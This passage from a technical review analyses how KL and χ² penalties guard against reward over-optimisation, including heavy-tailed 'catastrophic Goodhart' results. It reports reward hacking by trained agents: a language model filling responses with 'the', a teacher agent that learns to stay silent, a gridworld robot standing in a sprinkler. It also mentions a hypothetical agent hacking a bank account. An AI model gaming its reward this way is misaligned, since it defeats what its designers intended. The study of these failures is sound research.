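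Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction. They start with a set of rewards that designers consider possible and derive the penalty that protects against the worst of them. In a *robust* decision process, the agent maximises its value under the worst case in such a set. Derman and colleagues prove that when only the rewards are uncertain, every robust process is equivalent to a regularised one.

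For example, suppose the errors in the rewards of all the actions in a state form a vector of length at most α. The penalty is then α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, this vector has length 1 if the agent always chooses the same action and 0.71 if it chooses each half the time, so the agent incurs a smaller penalty by spreading its choices. If instead each action's reward has its own fixed lower limit, independent of the others, the agent can do no better than always choose the action with the highest lower limit. Randomising helps against an adversary who has to divide a budget between actions, or who reacts to the policy.

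Derman and colleagues also derive the KL penalty from a set of rewards. Their adversary can lower each reward by at most Δ\*(y), and where Δ\*(y) is negative, it must raise the reward by at least |Δ\*(y)|. The penalty is the same as in the other derivation, but Brekelmans and colleagues point out that their own robust set is larger and has a different shape. In the two-action example, only the worst case, in the second row of the table, belongs to the smaller set. Even the original reward is outside it, because the adversary must raise B's reward by at least 0.161. The same penalty can therefore correspond to different sets of errors, and the larger set gives the more informative guarantee.

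The equivalence can greatly reduce computation, because the agent no longer has to search for the worst case at every step. In a test on a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with a penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving for the worst case directly, and both methods gave the same values. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 seconds with the direct method.

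These tests also allowed for errors in the transition probabilities, which describe how actions change the state. That required a second penalty, which depends on both the value function and the policy. Derman and colleagues stress that a penalty on the policy alone accounts only for uncertain rewards. An agent whose KL penalty protects it against a flawed reward may still be wrong about what its actions will do.

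### Entropy or divergence?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward a policy for being random instead of penalising its distance from a reference policy. This approach, called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus of 1/β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y). With n actions, the entropy equals log n minus the KL divergence from a policy that chooses all actions equally often. The bonus therefore differs from a penalty with that reference policy only by the constant (1/β) log n, so both lead to the same policy.

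Researchers have nevertheless drawn opposite conclusions from the two forms. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that the entropy bonus protects against a set of altered rewards, but stated that it does not make a policy robust with respect to the reward on which it was trained. Brekelmans and colleagues dispute that statement, as well as an argument they report from the paper's appendix that stronger regularisation may make a policy less robust.

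The disagreement comes from the constant. Without the reference probabilities, the adversary's budget becomes Σ exp(β Δ(y)) ≤ 1. Leaving the rewards unchanged makes this sum equal to n, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the original reward is not in the set. In the worst case, the adversary does not lower any reward. In an example from Eysenbach and Levine, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the policy chooses the better action 73% of the time, and the worst case raises both rewards to 2.31. If the budget includes a uniform reference policy, the worst case makes both rewards 1.62 instead. The difference is log 2, the value of the constant (1/β) log n in this example. As regularisation gets stronger, β falls and this constant grows, so the set based on entropy moves further from the original reward and makes stronger regularisation look less robust.

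Both descriptions are mathematically correct and describe the same policy. But a guarantee of 2.31 is useless to designers who worry that the true rewards are lower than the proxy's, because no policy could earn that much even if the proxy were perfect. Brekelmans and colleagues' version is more useful, since it includes the original reward and allows some rewards to fall.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the theory by comparing maximum entropy training with standard training on four simulated control tasks. Only maximum entropy training did well under the worst-case reward, r(y) − log π(y). This was almost inevitable, because the average of that reward under the policy is the average original reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximum entropy training maximises this sum, while standard training ignores the entropy.

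The tests with altered environments are better evidence that random policies can be robust. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum entropy policy had learned many routes and often avoided it. In another, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole that the researchers moved in the most harmful direction. Only the maximum entropy policy succeeded when the hole was moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both policies failed when it was moved further.

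However, these tests involve a misplaced hole, not a flawed reward, so they provide little evidence about over-optimisation. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about altered environments also requires designers to train the agent on a more pessimistic reward if they want to protect performance on the given one, and the pessimistic reward can be hard to calculate.

### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee sets a minimum for the policy's reward, but optimisation may still fail to improve on the reference policy. In the worst case, all responses are worth the same, so the two policies earn equal reward. Under other changes in the robust set, training can lower the true reward. In the third row of the table, the regularised policy earns 0.983, which is above its guaranteed minimum of 0.961 but below the reference policy's 1.015.

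The minimum is also hard to interpret when the proxy is a reward model. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so a guarantee of at least 0.961 means little unless designers know what reward the reference policy would get. They need to compare the two policies, so they can shift the proxy by a constant to make its error, e(y), average zero under the reference policy. But unless the error is zero everywhere, the average of exp(βe) is then greater than 1, which exceeds the budget. The robust set alone can therefore never guarantee an improvement.

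A small change to the argument gives a bound that can. Calculate how far the error exceeds the budget:

c(β) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(y) exp(β e(y))

Subtracting this constant from the error makes it fit the budget exactly, so the guarantee applies to what is left. Adding the constant back gives, for any policy with KL divergence K,

true gain ≥ proxy gain − K/β − c(β)

where both gains are relative to the reference policy. The same bound follows from Ortega and Braun's formula for V if the proxy's error takes the place of the utility. It holds for every positive β, whatever value the designers used in training, so they can choose the one that gives the strongest guarantee. It also holds however the policy came to have a divergence of K. Stopping the training early therefore provides the same protection as a penalty that leads to the same proxy gain and divergence.

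The excess c(β) can grow very quickly with the size of an error. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about the harmful response, which has a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 2.2, c(β) is only 0.03 if the proxy overrates that response by 5 points, but 3.7 if it overrates it by 10 points.

The bound is simplest when the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy. In that case, c(β) = βs²/2. The total deduction, K/β + βs²/2, has the same form as the limit on gold reward in Aouad and colleagues' model, and choosing the best β in the same way gives

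true gain ≥ proxy gain − s√(2K)

The true gain can fall short of the proxy gain by at most 2 standard deviations when the divergence is 2 nats and by at most 4 when it is 8 nats, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the possible shortfall.

The earlier example with 1,000 options shows how cautious the bound is. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's average score of 4.6 was 2.3 above its true value. At the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, the bound allows a shortfall of 3.4 but still guarantees a true gain of more than 1.

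More generally, if the proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy with divergence K has a proxy gain of σ√(2K). The bound then guarantees an improvement whenever σ is greater than s, that is, whenever the scores vary more than the errors do. This is always true if the errors are unrelated to the true values, but it can be false if the proxy tends to overrate the worst responses, because the errors then cancel out some of the real differences in quality.

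The bound's reliability depends on errors too rare for designers to observe. At 20 nats of divergence, the bound allows a shortfall of 6.3 standard deviations. A normal distribution produces errors that large less than once in a billion draws, so no feasible sample from the reference policy could show whether the real errors are equally rare. At 200 nats, roughly the divergence beyond which Wolf and colleagues saw gold scores fall below zero, the allowed shortfall is 20 standard deviations. If extreme errors are common enough, the average of exp(βe) is infinite for every positive β, and the bound gives no guarantee at any divergence above zero.

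## When does a KL penalty fail to protect?

When extreme errors in the proxy are too common, a policy can have a tiny KL divergence from its reference policy and an enormous proxy score, yet achieve nothing of value. A KL penalty can also fail because the reference policy only imitates the people whose behaviour the designers trust.

### An enormous reward for a tiny divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, for example as t⁻³. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

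Suppose a response from the reference policy has a proxy score above t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. The average score is 1.5, and only one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A second policy follows the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise draws from the responses that score above a million. Those responses score 1.5 million on average, so the second policy's average score is about 1,500 points higher than the reference policy's.

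The new policy makes the extreme responses about 10¹⁵ times as likely, a log ratio of 34.5. But the KL divergence weights this ratio by only 0.001, so it adds 0.035 nats. All other responses become 0.1% less likely, which subtracts 0.001. The total is 0.034 nats, about the same KL divergence as moving a 50/50 choice to 63/37.

If the extreme scores are pure error and the responses that receive them are of ordinary quality, the average true value does not change. Even if those responses are unusually good or bad, the average of a normally distributed true value can rise or fall by at most 0.26 standard deviations at this divergence.

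A higher threshold gives an even larger gain in score relative to the KL divergence. Drawing from responses that score above a billion once in every 100,000 times raises the average score by 15,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.0005 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed proxy with a finite average score, any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The result covers language models because a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over complete responses.

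By contrast, a second theorem shows that a limit on KL divergence does limit the average of any quantity with a light tail under the reference policy. That average returns to its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero. Together, the two theorems show that when the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy score can grow without limit while the true value stays where it started. Neither theorem assumes that the error and the true value are independent.

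Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, but they mean only that optimisation achieves nothing. Marklund and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for outcomes much worse than deploying no agent. If the true value is also heavy-tailed, however, a small KL divergence does not limit the possible loss.

Exponential tails are the boundary case because the KL divergence from favouring a response grows with the logarithm of its rarity. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), drawing 0.1% of responses from those scoring above a million would raise the average score by about 1,000 points and the KL divergence by about 1,000 nats. With the power law, the logarithm of the rarity grows far more slowly than the score, so the same gain requires far less divergence.

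A stronger penalty does not solve the problem. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 100 points per nat, so the example policy loses 3.4 points to the penalty but gains 1,500. The regularised objective has no maximum at any β, because the total Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite.

For the same reason, the error lies outside every robust set. The adversary's budget limits the average of exp(βΔ). An error of 10,000 or more has a probability of 10⁻¹², but at β = 0.01 its exponential is at least 10⁴³. With a smaller β, the exponential still eventually grows faster than the probability falls, but this happens at a larger error. Shrinking all the errors by a constant factor has the same effect as reducing β, so the error exceeds the budget even when heavily scaled down. A limit on how much more likely any response can become would exclude the example policy.

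### Selecting high scores under heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues found a similar failure in agents that choose at random among responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises, because a very high score is then evidence of a large error and almost no evidence of quality. The quantilizer's cap still limits the harm, but extreme selection brings no benefit.

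In most of the best-of-n simulations, the true value had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the true value of the selected sample kept rising up to n = 65,536. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it rose at first, then began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With the heaviest tail, it never rose noticeably above zero.

Selection can also do harm if large errors tend to occur on bad responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the true value is never negative and averages 1. If the chance of an error above t falls as t⁻², responses that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If it falls as t⁻³, the average is about 0.000001. The thinner tail is worse in this example because it ties large errors more closely to low quality.

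### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value of the best regularised policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

The regularised policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(β × proxy score), which equals exp(β × true value) × exp(β × error). If true value and error are independent, the error factor does not affect the distribution of true values. The policy therefore achieves the same true value as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, but with a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. For this to hold at every β, the error's tail must be thinner than every exponential. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the objective has no maximum once β reaches 1.

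The doubtful assumption is that the true value and the error are independent. Suppose they are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, so that the proxy tends to overrate bad responses. Regularised optimisation then raises the average proxy score by 2β and lowers the average true value by 0.5β, so any amount of optimisation does harm, even though both distributions have light tails.

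Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome for normal distributions, but they assume that the true value varies more than the error. Selecting higher scores always raises the true value under that assumption, but the example above violates it.

An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still limit how far optimising the proxy raises the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to the rest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from responses with true values between −1 and 1. If we select responses whose score exceeds a threshold, their average true value approaches a limit as the threshold rises, whereas it would keep growing if the normal error were independent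 of the true value. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better of these responses are more likely to clear a high threshold.

Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 16% of each group score above 2, but 0.13% of wrong answers score above 6, compared with 0.00003% of correct ones. With enough samples, the highest-scoring answer is therefore almost certain to be wrong.

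Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall under heavy optimisation, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses with large errors also have features people dislike. They add that Gao's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

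Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, on random sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used 30,000 of these sequences for Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-Chat, a more realistic reference policy.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, which measures how quickly a power-law tail shrinks. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should settle at a steady value as the number of extreme observations used varies. Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on Llama's texts also looked approximately normal, and their Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier.

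Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses. Its log probability was about −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. By contrast, the example policy gained 1,500 points with a KL divergence of only 0.034 nats.

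The evidence favours light tails, but it is limited. If one response in a million had an extreme score, a sample of 16,000 would probably contain none. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the proxy score rather than the tail of its error, although a light-tailed score would be unlikely if the error were heavy-tailed. The tail may also depend on the prompt, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes, so a test that pools many prompts could miss a few heavy-tailed ones.

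A network that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If that maximum is very high, the example policy can still gain more in score than it loses to the KL penalty.

Rewards based on events in the world are more likely to have heavy tails. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the research, mentions financial returns and simulated robots that exploit faulty physics to get thousands of times the normal reward. An agent trained to maximise its expected wealth might try to hack its bank account to add an astronomical sum, even if the chance of success were tiny.

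Designers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap may make the proxy worse. If a trading agent's penalty for losses is capped, for example, it has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Would training find the failing policy?

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that training can reinforce a response only after the policy has produced it. In the example, a billion responses from the reference policy would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of including one that scores above a million. If one did appear, its score would be easy to spot.

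The post had claimed that it could be impossible to distinguish such a policy from the reference policy by its actions. Its author called the objection "fair criticism" and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried about future training methods whose workings developers cannot inspect and which lead agents to seek high rewards in situations they never encountered in training.

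The rarity of an extreme response offers less protection if the model can reach it through many small steps that each earn more reward. Kwa and colleagues created such a case by taking a reward model's score and adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on this proxy and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later, its responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

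The researchers designed the bonus to be exploitable, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can find an extreme response when it can get there gradually.

It may also matter whether developers penalise KL divergence or cap it. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that, with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence will most likely both grow without limit, in which case the true value may grow too. With a fixed cap, they expect little or no improvement in true value. Their informal reasoning is that making responses better uses up some of the permitted divergence, and once rare exploits supply most of the reward, the policy gains more reward by using that divergence to make the exploits more extreme.

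*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a limit on KL divergence can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. It shows that best-of-n remains under better control. For tails that shrink like exp(−√t), the average reward of best-of-n grows at most roughly as the square of log n, so going from a thousand samples to a million would multiply that bound by about four.

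A KL penalty can still help with ordinary reward models. In experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

Even with a well-behaved proxy, the protection from a KL penalty is only as good as its reference policy. A language model's reference policy is usually a network trained to imitate human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an excellent imitator can be an unsafe reference.

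Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), which is large when the imitator neglects something people do but hardly changes when it does something people never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. This adds only 0.01 nats to KL(people ‖ imitator). A new policy could then take the action half the time at a divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitator, although its divergence from the people would be infinite.

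More data cannot always remove that 1%. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how people behave, weighted by their prior probability and their fit to the data. For any hypothesis that fits, there is a variant in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then do something else. The two make the same predictions before the event, so data collected before then cannot change their relative probability. When the event occurs, the imitator still gives the variant some probability.

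Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction, to bound the KL divergence that a change of behaviour produces. Solomonoff induction represents each hypothesis as a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves the program's prior probability. If the instructions for the change of behaviour take 30 bits, the imitator gives the new behaviour a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A policy that switches to it therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 log 2, or about 21 nats, however long the behaviour lasts. The 30 bits are illustrative, and a realistic description would be longer.

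A KL penalty can fail to protect because seeking reward can have a short description. A program can search for the actions that lead to the most reward without containing a list of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after any unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward at a limited KL divergence. The limit depends on the length of the descriptions of the event, the reward function and a number that determines when the search stops, plus a constant for the search program. It does not depend on whether the demonstrators would ever act as this policy does.

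The agent can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, and copying uses none of its KL budget. More demonstrations help very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. The trillionth time step, for example, has a short description and happens only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

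The theorem assumes an imitator that has unlimited computation and uses Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to run. A real network could hardly assign a meaningful probability to the results of a search it cannot perform. The theorem is therefore better evidence that an optimiser can exploit careful uncertainty than it is a forecast of what current models will do.

### The teacher who says nothing

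Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. The agent ignored a low penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and it never learned under a high one. The researchers instead built the policy network to limit KL divergence to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

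With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral rating of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. It used much of its KL budget in the first few turns, because Mixtral assigns high probability to further silence once a transcript contains several empty turns. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy but could not follow it as consistently.

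GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's original teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. Doubling the length of the conversations under the same total KL budget left empty replies about as common at 10 nats and made them more common at 20. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance, since a policy can diverge once and then behave differently for the rest of a conversation with little further divergence.

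The experiment shows that a policy can switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the reference. It doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from imperfect imitation, because Cohen and colleagues had no human teacher's probabilities to compare with Mixtral's. They argue that a teacher who repeatedly says nothing probably appears in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats. But even if the reference copied human teachers perfectly, a 20-nat limit would let a policy always do something that they did in about one in 500 million conversations.

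Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising reward is not what makes silence simple, so the experiment does not test that step of their argument.

### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives an action only the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses about the demonstrator remain plausible:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
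|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator, equal weights | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The cautious imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to 80%, and it asks a person for help the rest of the time. If either hypothesis is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take action C, a policy with finite divergence from the imitator cannot take it either.

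The guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be among the plausible ones. Cohen and colleagues show that it is, with high probability, if the imitator considers it from the start and sets a low enough bar for plausibility.

The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite, so requests become rare, but the decline may be slow. For example, a probability that falls as t⁻⁰·³⁴ meets this condition but still produces about 14,000 requests in the first million decisions.

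Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of models might represent the plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might omit the hypothesis that matters.

Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on LessWrong objected that the method appears to work only until people want an AI system to do something they could not do themselves. One reader replied that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. Another disagreed, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps towards it are unlike anything they would have done. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance, but expect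 it to allow moderately superhuman results.

A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), relies on caution about rewards. Its Bayesian agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a very large loss is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

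## Do other divergences protect better than KL?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so some researchers have proposed penalties that grow with the ratio itself. The best known uses the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared), which protects against some heavy-tailed errors where a KL penalty fails. However, it is harder to estimate and often allows less improvement.

### How χ² divergence treats rare responses

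The χ² divergence is the average probability ratio under the policy, minus one:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) [π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1

The χ² divergence is 0.64 for the policy that moves from even odds to 90/10. If the reference policy chooses an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always chooses it, the χ² divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy drew 0.1% of its responses from a set that the reference policy draws from with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Its KL divergence was only 0.034 nats, but its χ² divergence is 0.001²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10¹². To keep χ² at 1, the policy could draw from that set only about once in a billion responses, which would add 0.0015 points to its average score instead of 1,500.

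This protection follows from a general limit. Let w be the ratio π/π₀. Moving from the reference policy to π changes the average of any quantity by the reference policy's average of (w − 1) × (quantity − its mean). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is √χ², so

change in average ≤ standard deviation × √χ²

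The scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so no policy with χ² = 1 can gain more than 0.87 points. If the chance of a score above t fell as t⁻² instead of t⁻³, the standard deviation would be infinite and the limit would disappear.

The penalty also changes the best policy. Suppose training maximises E[r(y)] − (1/2β) χ², where the factor of ½ makes the penalty match the KL penalty for small changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

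π(y) / π₀(y) = max(0, β(r(y) − c))

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of a harmful response with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL-regularised policy produced it 6% of the time when the proxy overrated it by 5 points, and almost always when the error was 10 points. With the χ² penalty and the same β of 2.2, the figures are 0.0012% and 0.0023%.

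### A guarantee for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* uses χ² divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. It assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. A learned reward also meets this assumption if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most 30% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.7.

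To derive the bound, subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation. The standardised proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = ρ × true reward + rest

The rest is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the limit above, a policy can raise the average of the rest by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Whatever proxy gain remains must come from the true reward, so

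true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

with both gains in standard deviations. If ρ = 0.7, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.714)/0.7, or about 0.41.

This example is the most favourable case, because its proxy gain equals √χ², the maximum possible. A policy reaches that maximum only if its probability ratios increase linearly with the proxy score, and its true gain is then exactly ρ√χ², or 0.7 here. The bound of 0.41 is therefore cautious. With ρ = 0.7, a policy is guaranteed a true gain only if its proxy gain exceeds 71% of the maximum for its divergence. With ρ = 0.3, the threshold is 95%.

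The bound leads to a penalty of σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that the penalty keeps the policy closer to its reference when the correlation ρ is weak. Designers must estimate ρ to set the penalty, and this is difficult when they cannot measure the true reward.

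A policy that exactly maximises the bound is never worse than the reference policy, which has a bound of zero. But sometimes no policy has a bound above zero, even though some policy is better than the reference under both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such examples for every correlation between 0 and 1. In these examples, much of the variation in the proxy comes from situations where the agent has no real choice. Prompts could have a similar effect in RLHF, because the policy cannot choose them. If some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, they add to the proxy's standard deviation.

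### Visited states as well as actions

For agents that act over many steps, the bound requires the divergence between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the action probabilities in each state can miss large changes in which states the agent visits.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it cannot leave, and training doubles that chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step, but the chance of getting stuck within 50 steps rises from 39% to 64%. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2% instead, the divergence per step is about ten times smaller, yet the chances of getting stuck within 500 steps are almost the same as in the first case. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on the average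 divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

The distinction makes no difference when a language model writes a single response to a prompt, because the model does not influence which prompt it receives. It could matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where earlier actions affect later situations.

Occupancy measures are usually impossible to calculate exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. This network's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, which they used to calculate the penalty.

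### Five experiments

They tested the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the true objective was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. In an RLHF test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the gold model was one with 8 billion. The last environment was a small grid where a robot watered tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

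The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and diabetes rewards in thousands. Each penalty has the strength that worked best for it. "Occupancy" means visited states and actions.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
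| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its reference policy. In the traffic simulation, a car stopped on the slip road so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast, while the cars behind it waited indefinitely.

Switching from KL to χ² made a large difference only in the tomato grid. In the diabetes test it added little, and nearly all the improvement came from measuring visited states. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on visited states without the actions gave the best result, −10.24.

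The stronger argument for χ² is that it was easier to tune. In the RLHF test, the χ² penalty beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tried, and the KL penalty at two. Ease of tuning matters because designers cannot choose the best strength by looking at the true reward, as the researchers did. Even at the best strength, one of the five KL runs collapsed, winning only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five χ² runs each won between 52% and 54%.

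The method also fell short of the theorem's guarantee in practice. In the diabetes test, a χ² penalty at least as strong as the theory requires gave a true reward of −113, well below the reference policy's −72.6. A policy that exactly maximised the bound could not do worse than the reference policy, so the cause was presumably the estimated divergence or imperfect training.

### Coverage

Two papers by Audrey Huang and colleagues develop χ² methods for language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduces *χ² preference optimisation*, a variant of DPO. Solving the χ² formula for the reward gives the ratio π/π₀ itself instead of its logarithm, so small differences in reward can no longer produce huge ratios. If rewards differ by at most 10 points and β = 1, a response can be up to 22,000 times as likely under the KL-regularised policy as under the reference policy,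 but at most 11 times as likely under the χ² policy.

The guarantee these methods offer depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the reference policy does what a good policy would do. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of s under the reference policy, then the proxy's estimate of any policy's gain is off by at most s√χ², where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference policy. If we choose the policy that maximises proxy gain − s√χ², its true gain is at least this maximum. The maximum is at least as high as any competitor's value, which is in turn at least the competitor's true gain minus 2s√χ², using the competitor's own χ². The guarantee therefore needs the reference policy to cover only one good competitor, however badly it covers everything else.

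The relevant measure of coverage is the competitor's average probability ratio, 1 + χ². Suppose the competitor gives 1% of its probability to excellent responses with a combined reference probability of one in a million, and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its largest ratio is 10,000, but its average is about 101. √χ² is therefore about 10, and the chosen policy falls short of the competitor by at most 20s.

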